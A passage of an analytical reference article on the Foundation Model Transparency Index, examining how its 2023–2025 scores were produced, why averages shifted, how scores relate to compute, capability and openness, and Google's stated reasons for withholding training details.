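The scorers decide whether an answer meets the indicator's criteria, but they don't verify that it is true. The published procedure doesn't include inspecting company records, interviewing data workers or measuring energy use. For team-prepared reports, the researchers accept only what the company has published, and exclude press reports because the company may not have confirmed them.

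The scorers have also tended to give companies the benefit of the doubt. In 2023 they usually rounded up when an answer seemed worth half a point. But they require companies to state their answers explicitly, even when an answer seems obvious, such as who owns the computers a company trained on. This lets other people repeat the scoring and leaves a public statement that someone with better information can challenge.

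How far an outsider could test these statements varies a great deal.

**What an outsider could test (assessment made for this reference)**

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and training code | Download them and run them |
| Name of the web crawler | Look for it in the access logs of websites |
| Public datasets used | Confirm that they exist, and test whether the model can recite passages from them; neither test shows that the list is complete |
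| Chips, duration, energy and operations | Check whether the figures are consistent with each other |
| No human-made data, or no user data | Compare with statements by suppliers, workers or other parts of the company |
| Cost, headcounts, wages and division of compute | Very little without access to records or staff |

Consistency checks need only arithmetic, and they can turn up errors. In 2024 Writer reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 GPU-hours. But if all the chips ran throughout,

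1,024 × 74 × 24 ≈ 1.82 million GPU-hours

which is twice as many. Writer's other figures help to show which number is wrong. It reported 812 MWh of energy and 8.2 × 10²³ operations. An A100 of the type usual in large clusters draws up to about 400 watts and can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second in the standard format for training.

| | With 910,000 GPU-hours | With 1.82 million GPU-hours |
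|---|---:|---:|
| Power per chip, including overheads | 892 watts | 446 watts |
| Share of the chip's maximum speed | 80% | 40% |

The second column is much more plausible (calculation made for this reference). Large training runs rarely get near 80% of a chip's maximum speed, and 892 watts would be more than twice what the chip can draw. The stated GPU-hours are therefore probably half the true figure, and a rival relying on them would plan for only half the chip time it needed. Bommasani and colleagues quote the numbers in their paper without noting the conflict. IBM's 2025 report has a similar mismatch between its GPU-hours and its 120 days of training.

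Neither case suggests dishonesty, since someone collecting figures from several departments under a deadline can easily mix up two runs or count a pause as training time. Companies also have reasons to be accurate: they publish these answers under their own names, and customers may rely on them. But a figure that passes the consistency check can still be wrong, particularly if the company calculated it from the other figures instead of measuring it.

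This problem is most serious for the upstream indicators, where the highest scorers are furthest ahead. Of these 34 indicators, only code access requires a company to release something an outsider can run. For most of the rest, a reader has to trust the company's account. It is even harder to test a company's claim that it did not do something, such as IBM's statement that it had acquired no new human-made data.

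## How far scores from the three editions can be compared

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes this as an improvement in transparency followed by a decline. The average can also change because the researchers scored different companies, collected the answers differently or asked different questions. The published scores let us calculate exactly how much the choice of companies matters and put some limits on the effects of the other causes.

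### Different companies

Let M be the mean of all companies in an edition, and S the mean of only those that appear in both of the editions being compared. The change from 2024 to 2025 is then

M₂₅ − M₂₄ = (S₂₅ − S₂₄) + (M₂₅ − S₂₅) − (M₂₄ − S₂₄)

The terms on the right give the change at companies that stayed, the effect of those that joined, and the effect of those that left.

The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025. The four newcomers in 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged 62.6, and included that year's highest scorer (the BigCode group, with 85) and lowest (Adept, with 33).

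**Where the changes in the average came from, in points (calculation made for this reference)**

| Source of the change | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Companies that stayed | +18.9 | −6.1 |
| Companies that joined | −0.3 | −8.5 |
| Companies that left | +2.4 | −2.6 |
| Total (rounded) | +20.9 | −17.2 |

The change in which companies were scored accounts for about 11 of the 17 points lost in 2025, or 65%. The other 6.1 points reflect changes in the questions, the reporting and the disclosures. By contrast, nine tenths of the 2024 rise came from the eight developers that stayed in the index.

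The newcomers' effect in 2025 is partly due to reporting, because none of the four wrote its own report, which usually means a lower score. In 2024 all six newcomers wrote their own, and Bommasani and colleagues found that they averaged 57.5, within a point of the other companies' average.

The newcomers explain less of the drop in upstream scores. The average share of upstream points fell from 46% to 27%. The nine companies that stayed averaged 33% in 2025 (calculation made for this reference), so the drop would still have been 13 percentage points without the newcomers. Some of that drop reflects the absence of the BigCode group, which had earned all 32 upstream points.

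### Different ways of collecting the answers

The questions stayed the same in 2024, but Stanford CRFM (2024) calls the switch to company reports "the big change" in the process. New information added an average of 14.2 points per developer. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44, so roughly 7 points of the 21-point rise from 2023 must have come from something else, such as new flagship models or documents that the 2023 search had missed.

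AI21 Labs' score rose by 50 points to 75 in 2024, probably because of both new information and information that had been overlooked. About half of the 75 points were for new information, which leaves a dozen or so points of the gain for information that was already public when the reporting began. AI21 told customers on its website that the high score "underscores the reliability" of its models, but the same model had scored 25 seven months earlier.

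All nine companies that stayed wrote reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not do so in 2025.

**Average scores of the nine companies (calculation made for this reference)**

| Companies | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven that wrote reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Anthropic and Mistral | 53.0 | 32.0 | −21.0 |
| All nine | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

Among companies that wrote a report for both the 2024 and 2025 editions, the average score hardly fell. Mistral, which wrote no report in 2025, lost 37 points, two thirds of the net loss for all nine companies. The missing report is one likely reason, and the change of model is another. In 2024 Mistral chose to be scored on Mistral 7B, a small model with open weights, while the 2025 edition covers Medium 3, which is closed. Mistral's upstream score fell from 15 to zero. Anthropic also wrote no report in 2025,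 but it replied to its initial scores and lost only five points.

The average score of the other seven companies changed little, but individual scores changed a lot in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost an average of 12. The nine companies' scores ranged from 41 to 75 in 2024 and from 18 to 95 in 2025. "Companies diverged" would summarize these results better than "companies became more secretive".

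Six companies have a score in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

The order of the companies largely reversed between 2023 and 2025, with a rank correlation of −0.66 (calculated for this reference). Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. Harder questions alone would lower everyone's score without reversing the order, so the reversal is better evidence of a change in company behaviour than the fall in the average. It isn't conclusive, because the 2025 questions also cover different topics, and some companies may be stronger on the new ones.

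### Different questions

Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 are new, only nine are unchanged, and the researchers derived the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. The most direct way to measure how these changes affect scores would be to score the same answers under both sets of rules. Nobody has done this for the whole index, but two reports on AI21 Labs, both with scoring notes, allow a small trial. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) covers the Jurassic-2 model, and Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* covers its successor in the 2025 edition, Jamba 1.6.

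**AI21 Labs' 2024 answers under the 2025 notes (assessment made for this reference)**

| Answer that earned a point in 2024 | Likely result under the 2025 notes |
|---|---|
| 1.2 trillion tokens of training data | Point |
| 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPUs | Point |
| Amazon and Google as cloud providers | Point |
| 6.00 × 10²³ operations | Zero, because the answer doesn't explain how the company arrived at the figure |
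| 8 weeks of training | Zero, because the answer gives no hardware hours |

So AI21 Labs could have repeated all five answers and still lost two points. Merging old questions had a similar effect. The 2024 edition had separate points for data workers' wages, location and protections, while the 2025 edition has one point for all three.

Other changes made points easier to earn. In the 2024 edition, a company could not earn the point for data sources just by saying that its data came from "licensed sources". The 2025 edition has an indicator for acquisition methods, and AI21 Labs earned that point by naming broad categories such as public, licensed and model-generated data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta earned the same point by listing public data, licensed data and data from its own products, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

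The treatment of secrecy clauses changed as well. In 2024 AI21 Labs wrote that its contracts did not let it describe labour protections publicly, and it got a zero. In 2025 it wrote that its contracts barred it from naming its data suppliers or disclosing what it paid them, and it earned the point for payment but not the one for sources.

AI21 Labs also reused some of its 2024 text in 2025, and the score for the same information depended on the question. Its list of datasets, which names Common Crawl, Wikipedia, BookCorpus, arXiv and Stack Exchange, earned the point for data sources in 2024. In 2025 the same sentence earned the point for public datasets but scored zero for replicability. A sentence about its data pipeline earned a point for disclosing the use of human labour in 2024 and a point for data processing methods in 2025.

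The overall effect of the changes on the average score is unclear, because the researchers added several questions that few companies answer, such as the cost of the model, but also dropped some that almost nobody had answered. In 2024, only the BigCode group earned points for disclosing the copyright status of its data, its licences, the people who created it, or the personal information in it.

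Wan and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the same companies' answers on the nine indicators that did not change. They publish examples of what changed in the answers but no combined score. A combined score would be the cleanest available measure of the trend, though nine indicators would cover only a small part of what the index measures.

A new edition with the same indicators would help more. Wan and colleagues mention a future 2026 edition. At the end of July 2026, the index's website still listed the December 2025 edition as current and gave no new indicators.

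### What companies stopped disclosing

All nine companies had a different flagship model in 2025, and they declined to give information about it that they had given about the old one. Because the model had changed, they did not necessarily retract anything. The 2024 reports are still online, and a rival can still read how much text AI21 Labs used for Jurassic-2, but outsiders lose up-to-date information.

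**Training information disclosed in 2024 but missing in 2025 (classification made for this reference)**

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Kind of information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | Number of parameters instead | Fact |
| AI21 Labs | Compute and training time | Not disclosed | Facts |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as compute provider | Not disclosed | Fact |
| Meta | 16,000 A100 chips | Type of chip and total chip-hours, but not the number of chips | Fact |
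| Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | Training stages and objectives | Not enough for a point | Description |
| Meta | Instructions for people creating data | Not enough for a point | Procedure |
| Mistral | Weights of the flagship model | Closed model | Artefact |

**Facts.** AI21 Labs' figures were useful for planning. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the figures for Jurassic-2 imply a model of about

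6.00 × 10²³ / (6 × 1.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 83 billion parameters

The estimate, calculated for this reference, is too high if the compute figure includes experiments. The company didn't say whether it does. AI21 Labs discloses that the larger version of Jamba 1.6 uses 94 billion parameters for each token, but it gives neither the compute nor the amount of data, so an outsider can't calculate either. A rival would have to decide how much text to train such a model on, which directly affects the budget. It could consult published research or run small trials, so the missing information is more an inconvenience than an obstacle.

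The name of OpenAI's cloud provider is almost useless to anyone training a model. Meta missed the hardware point because the indicator requires the number of chips, but what it now discloses is arguably more useful. It reports a cumulative 7.38 million hours on H100 chips for initial training, which would cost about $17 million at the $2.25 per hour that IBM assumed for its own chips (calculation made for this reference). The number of chips alone doesn't allow such an estimate, since it doesn't show how long they ran.

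Wan and colleagues report that only about half the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives in 2025, fewer than in earlier editions. How much knowledge rivals lose as a result depends on how informative the earlier descriptions were. In 2024, AI21 Labs earned the point for stages by naming three: initial training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It earned the point for objectives with a few more sentences, starting with next-word prediction. A competent team would learn very little from either answer. Critics complained in 2023 that OpenAI earned points for GPT-4's methods without disclosing anything of substance, so rivals may have lost hardly any knowledge when OpenAI later lost those points.

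Meta's loss is more serious because Llama 4 has no technical report. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 covered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in detail, including many of the settings. A Llama 4 report could have contained the kind of explanation that makes DeepSeek's R1 paper valuable, but its absence would lower Meta's score on the index by only a handful of points.

Meta's missing instructions are the only clear case of a company losing a point over a missing procedure. The instructions would save a rival some work in post-training, but the rival would still need to find good people and check what they produce.

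AI21 Labs disclosed less procedural detail in 2025 than in 2024 but lost no points for the omission. Its 2024 report included the work order for an outside firm, which specified four rounds of evaluation, up to 15,000 prompts, and agreement among three people on each response. The 2025 report keeps the criteria for judging responses, such as bias, accuracy and consistency, but leaves out the number of rounds, prompts and people. The work had moved to an internal team, so the old numbers may no longer apply, but another team could still use them to plan its own data collection.

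The company's answer on hardware also became vaguer. It previously gave exact counts of two kinds of chip, but now gives "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. It received the point for both answers.

Mistral's switch to a closed flagship model is a large practical loss for users but a much smaller one for teams that want to learn how to train a model. Mistral's loss of 15 other upstream points probably matters more to those teams, although the published breakdown of the company's score decline doesn't specify which facts or descriptions those points covered.

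The examples suggest that the information lost as scores fell was mostly facts and brief descriptions, with Meta as the main exception. Knowledge that none of the three editions covered, such as how a company designs its reinforcement learning tasks, could have become more or less public without affecting any score.

### What IBM and Writer added

IBM gained 31 points, of which 12 were upstream, 6 were on the model and 13 were downstream. Writer's gain of 16 points was less relevant to training, because 11 were downstream and only 5 were upstream or on the model.

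Some of IBM's upstream gain came from questions that did not exist in 2024, including those on the cost of the model, the organisation chart and the division of compute. These points can't show that IBM became more willing to answer, because there are no earlier answers to compare them with. But the new questions did bring out new information, such as IBM's breakdown of its compute, which is a rare guide to how much experimentation a newcomer should budget for. For a team planning a small model, that is probably more useful than the token count that AI21 Labs stopped disclosing.

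## Do low scores mean that more knowledge is missing?

A low upstream score means that a company has published little about how it trained its model. To find out whether outsiders are also missing a lot of knowledge, we need a way to define how much is missing without using the index.

### The knowledge gap

Suppose a competent team wants to build a model of quality q. Let P(q) be its cost if it works from public information alone, and K(q) its cost if it also has everything the original developer knows about training. The knowledge gap is

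G(q) = P(q) − K(q)

An expensive model doesn't automatically have a large gap, because costs that are the same with or without the undisclosed knowledge cancel out. The gap is the cost of repeating the developer's experiments and of using less efficient methods until the team finds better ones.

Sometimes no budget would let the team catch up in a useful time. It is then easier to fix the budget at b and measure the loss of quality:

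L(b) = quality with the developer's knowledge − quality from public information alone

Public information includes what other companies and universities have published. A company can therefore keep a method secret without leaving a gap if someone else has described the same method. DeepSeek's R1 paper probably narrowed the gap for other companies' reasoning models without changing their scores on the index. Released weights are also public information, so the gap is smaller for a team that starts from someone else's model than for a team that trains from scratch.

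Companies with the same score can withhold very different amounts of knowledge. For example, two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each earn 8 upstream points, all for naming data sources and processing steps. Alder trained its model with methods from published papers and a few settings of its own. Birch found a way to write synthetic examples that lets a model learn the same material with a third of the compute, and it has told nobody.

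| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Upstream points | 8 | 8 |
| Cost with the company's knowledge | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost from public information alone | $22 million | $60 million |
| Knowledge gap | $2 million | $40 million |

Now suppose Alder deletes its web pages, while Birch discloses its chips, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, costs and organisation chart. Alder's score falls to 0 points and Birch's rises to 14, but the gaps hardly change, and Birch's is still 20 times as large as Alder's.

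Midjourney and xAI both scored 14 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues report that the two had the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. But Midjourney V7 makes images, while xAI's Grok 3 is a large language model. Matching one model would require very different knowledge from matching the other, and the equal scores are no reason to expect that the same amount of knowledge is missing for both.

### Scores compared with compute, capability and openness

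In practice, companies with lower scores might still have larger gaps, because those with more valuable secrets may guard them more carefully. Nobody has measured the gap for the 13 flagship models of 2025, so researchers can only compare the scores with things that should be related to the gap.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, publishes two of these measures, an estimate of training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of language models into a single number. The third measure comes from the European Open Source AI Index, hosted at Radboud University in the Netherlands. It ranks models on 14 criteria, including whether the developer has released and documented the data, the training code and the weights.

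**The 2025 flagship models on four measures (compiled for this reference; a dash marks a model left out of that comparison)**

| Company and model | Index score | Upstream points | Training compute (operations) | Capability | Order in European index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 34 | 5.7 × 10²³ | – | 3 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 23 or 24 | – | – | – |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 18 or 19 | – | – | – |
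| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 46 | 3 | – | 143.1 | – |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 8 | – | 146.2 | – |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 6 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 1 | – | 147.1 | – |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 11 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 31 | 7 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 | 4 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B | 26 | 6 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 | 2 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | – | 135.3 | – |
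| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | – | – | – |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 | – |

IBM reported the compute figure for its base model, and Epoch AI estimated the other four. The last column gives only the order in which the four models appear on the European list of July 2025.

**Rank correlations with the outside measures (calculated for this reference)**

| Measure | Companies | With the index score | With upstream points |
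|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compute | 5 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Compute, with three more companies placed by assumption | 8 | −0.29 | −0.79 |
| Capability | 8 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Capability, with IBM placed last by assumption | 9 | 0.22 | −0.19 |
| Openness | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These numbers need a lot of caution because they cover so few companies. Even with all 13, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.56, positive or negative, for chance alone to produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. With eight companies the threshold is about 0.74, and with five only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would meet the 5% standard.

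**Compute.** Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute are also the most opaque. The correlation of −0.90 is consistent with this, but a random ordering of five companies would produce one at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in 12. Most of the companies the observation is about are also missing from the five, because Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.

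These three can be added by assuming that each used more compute than Qwen3 and less than Grok 3. That is plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic, since Epoch AI estimates 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for the later GPT-5. The assumption is more of a guess for Google. With them included, the correlation is −0.79 for upstream points and only −0.29 for the full score. Developers of larger models therefore seem to publish less about training, though not clearly less overall.

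A larger run doesn't necessarily involve more secret knowledge. Much of the difference is money and chips, which a competent team is assumed to have. But knowledge that cuts compute by a given percentage is more valuable on a larger run. Grok 3's estimated compute is about 620 times that of IBM's final run, so a method that cut both by a tenth would save xAI about 620 times as many operations as IBM.

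Compute is also a poor guide to how much a rival could learn. R1 and Grok 3 have almost the same capability score, although Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 100 times as much compute. A team that wanted a model at this level would do better to copy R1 than Grok 3. R1's training in step-by-step reasoning probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which scored 133.0, and R1 gained 6.7 points with about 6% more compute. By comparison, OpenAI's first GPT-4o scored only 3 points more than the original GPT-4, released 14 months earlier.

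Among the eight companies compared, those with stronger models have higher total scores. We would expect the opposite if companies with more valuable secrets scored lower. The stronger models' higher totals come mainly from the many points OpenAI, Google and Anthropic earned for their policies and risk evaluations. Upstream points have almost no relation to capability in this group.

The result depends heavily on which companies are included. IBM's Granite is a small model and would very likely rank below all eight. Adding IBM in last place reduces the correlation with the total score from 0.74 to 0.22 and reverses the sign of the correlation with upstream points. If Writer and AI21 Labs also ranked below the eight, the upstream correlation would be −0.55. The order within the eight is also uncertain, because R1, Qwen3 and Grok 3 are within 0.7 points of each other and each has an uncertainty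 range more than six points wide.

The European list of July 2025 ranks DeepSeek's R1 first for openness among the four flagship models, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3, IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama 4. The correlation between this ranking and the transparency index is exactly zero. IBM has three times as many upstream points as DeepSeek but ranks below it, and Alibaba has the fewest of the four but ranks second. The list shows no scores, so neighbouring models may be tied.

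The August 2026 version of the European Open Source AI Index ranks R1 first, followed by Granite, Llama 4, AI21 Labs' Jamba and Qwen. This ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with the 2025 transparency scores. But its entries for Granite and Jamba cover newer models than those scores do, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the two indexes would rank the same models.

The two indexes rank models differently partly because they count different things. IBM earned upstream points for disclosing energy, water, headcounts and cost, none of which is among the European criteria. But the European ranking doesn't measure the knowledge gap either, since it also gives credit for peer-reviewed papers and licences. The disagreement shows that a model's position depends a great deal on what the researchers chose to count.

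### When a zero hides little and a one leaves a lot untold

The knowledge gap can be written roughly as a sum over the topics that the indicators cover, plus everything else:

G ≈ v₁(1 − d₁) + v₂(1 − d₂) + … + R

Here v is what full knowledge of a topic would save the team, d is the share of that knowledge already public from any source, and R is the value of missing knowledge that no indicator covers. The sum is approximate because some pieces of knowledge are useful only together. A company's count of zeros would match this sum only if every topic were worth the same, every point meant complete disclosure, every zero meant nothing was public, and R were zero.

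**A zero can hide something outsiders already know.** Only IBM and Writer earned the point for the compute in the final training run. Yet Epoch AI has estimates for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, four of the 11 companies that missed it. Outsiders can calculate three of these from public facts, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed how much data they used, and their released models show how many parameters are active at a time. The link also works in reverse. Qwen3 has 22 billion active parameters, so the usual rule of thumb gives

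4.8 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 22 × 10⁹) ≈ 36 trillion tokens

of training data (calculation made for this reference).

xAI's case is more striking, because the company earned only one upstream point. Epoch AI still gives a compute estimate for Grok 3 and rates it "likely", a level of confidence between "speculative" and "confident".

 For o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Medium 3 there is no estimate, so those zeros do hide a number.

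Even an exact number would save a builder little. It would help with planning the budget, but the builder would still have to choose the data mixture and settings. So v in the formula is small for this topic, whether or not the company has disclosed the number.

**A company can score a one without disclosing its important choices.** IBM earned the point for web crawling by naming its crawler, IBMCrawlerBot, and stating that it follows robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell crawlers what to avoid. This is useful to website owners, but a builder would rather know which sites the crawler visited and how much text IBM kept from each. The point doesn't require either.

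Training code is a more serious case, because a builder who sees that IBM earned the point for it might expect to find the program that produced Granite. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for the next generation, Granite 4.0, reads "No training code found". Both results can be right, because they cover different models and use different criteria. A company can earn the transparency index's point with code that differs from what it used, while the European criterion requires the full source code for data processing, training and tuning.

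Both errors exaggerate the differences between companies. A high scorer may have left out a lot on the many indicators where it earned points, so its gap is larger than its score suggests. A low scorer has many zeros, some of them for information that is already public or of little use. The leading laboratories probably have more of the missing knowledge that no indicator covers, which could offset this exaggeration. Since nobody knows how large R is for any company, the scores can't be corrected.

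### Fully open projects

OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. The transparency index leaves out such projects because it now scores only companies. OLMo is still a useful test of the index's questions because Ai2 publishes far more about training than almost any company does.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, ranked OLMo first when it launched its Openness Index. The OLMo 3 release included the training data, the software, full details of how Ai2 trained the model to reason, and a new post-training dataset called Dolci. The European Open Source AI Index contrasts OLMo with Meta's Llama, where very little besides the weights is open.

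OLMo 3 earns 16 of the 18 points in Artificial Analysis's scoring, or 89 on a scale of 0 to 100. A model can earn up to 6 points for the availability of its weights and up to 12 for transparency about its data and methods. OLMo 3 has full marks for sharing its data, methods and training code, but it lost two points because its data licence requires attribution. The Swiss model Apertus also scores 89, while OpenAI's o3 scores 6, or one point out of 18.

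**How a project like OLMo would probably do on the upstream indicators (assessment made for this reference)**

| Likely result | Indicators | Count |
|---|---|---:|
| Pass, because the released data, code and reports contain the answer | Acquisition methods; public datasets; synthetic data sources and purpose; all three on data processing; all five on data properties; stages; objectives; code access | 15 |
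| Pass if the project describes each source or states that it has none | Crawling; usage data (2); licensed data (2); human-made data (3) | 8 |
| Pass only if the project publishes extra figures | Compute (9); organisation chart; cost | 11 |

With only the first 15 points, OLMo would rank ahead of DeepSeek but behind IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. It could score much higher with the right documentation. BigCode, another open project, earned all 32 upstream points in 2024, when it wrote its own report.

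OLMo could also earn a point that all 13 companies missed in 2025, for reporting overlap between training data and tests. Anyone with the full training data can search it for the test questions, but Ai2 itself would have to publish the result for it to count.

OLMo's developer would have more trouble with the index's 12 indicators on usage data and impact, which include the number of monthly users and the largest business customers. A project whose models anyone can download has no way to count most of its users. It would also lose points if it had no system for enforcing an acceptable use policy. Critics of the 2023 edition made the same point about BLOOM-Z. These zeros would lower OLMo's total, but they wouldn't mean that any information about how to train it was missing.

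A team that wants to build a model of OLMo's quality is missing almost no knowledge, because it can download OLMo's data and code and run the training again. It might still not know the reasons behind some choices, which would matter if it wanted to build a different model.

Open projects also reduce how much knowledge other builders are missing. Suppose a company's secret recipe produces a model no better than OLMo 3 at about the same cost. A builder could use OLMo's recipe instead and would lose almost nothing from the company's secrecy, even if the company had earned no upstream points.

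### What blocks of zeros do establish

The index gives the strongest evidence of missing knowledge when a company scores zero on a whole group of indicators. A company that published a procedure for filtering its data would have to name the steps, and naming them all would earn at least one point. A company that scored zero on all 20 data indicators therefore almost certainly hasn't published a procedure for preparing its data. The low thresholds for earning a point make a group of zeros more informative, although they also make a one hard to interpret.

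Companies often earn no points on a whole group of indicators. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies earned none on data properties, which include the amount of data and its languages and subjects. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned none on compute. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none on the 20 data indicators, and OpenAI earned one. AI21 Labs came third overall but was among the eight with no points on data properties, so a reader looking for undisclosed information should check the group scores as well as the total.

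A single zero is weaker evidence, since a company may have published something close to what the indicator requires, as DeepSeek did with its GPU-hours, or a searcher may have missed a document. But OpenAI wrote its own report, and all 13 companies had a chance to correct their scores, so oversight probably doesn't explain 19 or 20 zeros in a row.

Blocks of zeros therefore give a lower bound on how much a company has left undisclosed. It has disclosed almost nothing in those areas, and it may also have left out important details in areas where it earned points, or on topics the index doesn't cover. The bound applies to what the company itself has published about its flagship model. It doesn't measure the size of the knowledge gap. Estimating that would take other evidence, such as replication attempts, expert surveys or the time rivals need to catch up.

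Mistral earned no upstream points and OpenAI earned one, so they disclosed almost equally little about training. But DeepSeek's R1 scored higher on capability than Mistral Medium 3, and anyone could download R1 months before Medium 3 came out. A team willing to start from R1's weights could probably match Mistral's model without learning any of its secrets. No openly released model in the comparison came within seven capability points of OpenAI's o3, so OpenAI probably withheld much more that a rival could have used under the 33 upstream indicators where it scored zero.

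## What companies say they withhold, and what disclosure laws bring out

A company that wrote its own report for the 2025 index could explain why it left a question unanswered. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* contains Google's explanations. Google earned 8 of the 34 upstream points, and its answers for the other 26 vary considerably.

**How Google answered the upstream indicators (count made for this reference)**

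| Answer | Indicators |
|---|---:|
| Earned the point | 8 |
| Answered, but too vaguely or incompletely | 9 |
| Declined, citing attacks on training data or other security risks | 5 |
| Declined, citing the lack of a standard way to measure | 3 |
| Declined, citing trade secrets and reverse engineering | 2 |
| Declined, citing confidential business information | 1 |
| Declined without a reason | 6 |

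Companies gave a competitive reason for only three of the 26 zeros. Nine of the zeros weren't refusals to disclose. For example, Google disclosed that it trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips, but it didn't get the point because it didn't give the number of groups.

In its answers on data and the first few compute questions, Amazon declines 11 times and never gives a reason (count made for this reference). Anthropic's report doesn't contain the company's own replies, because the index's researchers compiled it. But Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and Google as companies that cite security as a reason for withholding some information.

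A company that refuses to disclose something expects disclosure to harm it. The harm could come from rivals, courts, attackers or bad publicity. Only a concern about rivals suggests that the company is protecting practical training knowledge, and even then it may be protecting a business plan.

### Google's reasons, one by one

**Trade secrets.** Google withholds its training compute because the number, combined with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If Google had disclosed 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the index's sample answer, a rival would learn only the product of the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. The model might have 100 billion active parameters and have been trained on 83 trillion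 tokens, or 400 billion and 21 trillion (calculation made for this reference). If Google also disclosed the number of tokens, the rival could work out the number of active parameters.

So Google is right that a rival could learn more from the numbers together than separately. The rival would learn how Google balanced model size against the amount of data, and could skip some trials. But it would learn nothing about the data mixture, the filters or the reinforcement learning tasks. The estimate would also be rough, because the index accepts numbers rounded to one significant figure and counts post-training, where the rule of thumb works less well. DeepSeek and Alibaba already let outsiders make this calculation for their models, so rivals have recent examples to learn from.

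Google adds that people could use the numbers to reverse engineer its models and find security weaknesses. It doesn't explain how, and knowing the number of operations doesn't give anyone access to the weights.

Companies also raise concerns about trade secrets outside the index. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, partly to protect trade secrets. This suggests that the concern is sincere, but not that everything they want to protect is valuable.

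Google says that publishing the cost of its model could expose its research investments and product roadmaps. This competitive concern is more about strategy than method. The indicator requires only a single total in dollars, from which a rival would learn how much Google was willing to spend. A breakdown like IBM's would reveal more.

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants text where a company is likely to collect it, hoping to change how the trained model behaves. Google gives this or a related security risk as its reason for not naming public datasets, sources of user or human-made data, or third parties with access to the data.

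The security argument is strongest for public datasets that anyone can edit, because an attacker who knows that a company uses one can alter it before the next collection. But Google already discloses that it uses public web pages, so an attacker knows that planting text on websites might work. The argument is much weaker for third-party access, where Google could have earned the point by naming one auditor. Wan and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic disclosed enough about their defences against model theft to earn the point on that topic, and think companies can be this open about security with little or no loss of protection.

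**No standard method.** Google gives this reason for withholding energy, carbon and water figures. Precise comparisons between companies may well be impossible, but the index accepts an estimate to one significant figure. Its sample answer simply divides the training compute by a published figure for the chip's efficiency:

energy = 5 × 10²⁵ operations / (3.74 × 10²¹ operations per MWh) ≈ 1 × 10⁴ MWh

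An outsider could run the same calculation backwards to estimate compute from energy. A company that wants to hide its compute therefore has a reason to hide its energy use too. Google doesn't mention this, so it is only a possible motive.

### Copyright suits and company choice

Google doesn't mention copyright in any of its upstream answers. Wan and colleagues nevertheless think copyright suits discourage companies from disclosing training data, and cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in one such case. A company has little to gain from writing in a public report that it fears being sued, so it may leave out an important reason for withholding data.

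If a company withholds its list of datasets because it fears lawsuits, the list may hold little that a builder needs, since the company could be using the same web pages and books as everyone else. Fear of lawsuits can't explain why companies withhold compute figures. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat compute as a competitive advantage because they have invested so much in it.

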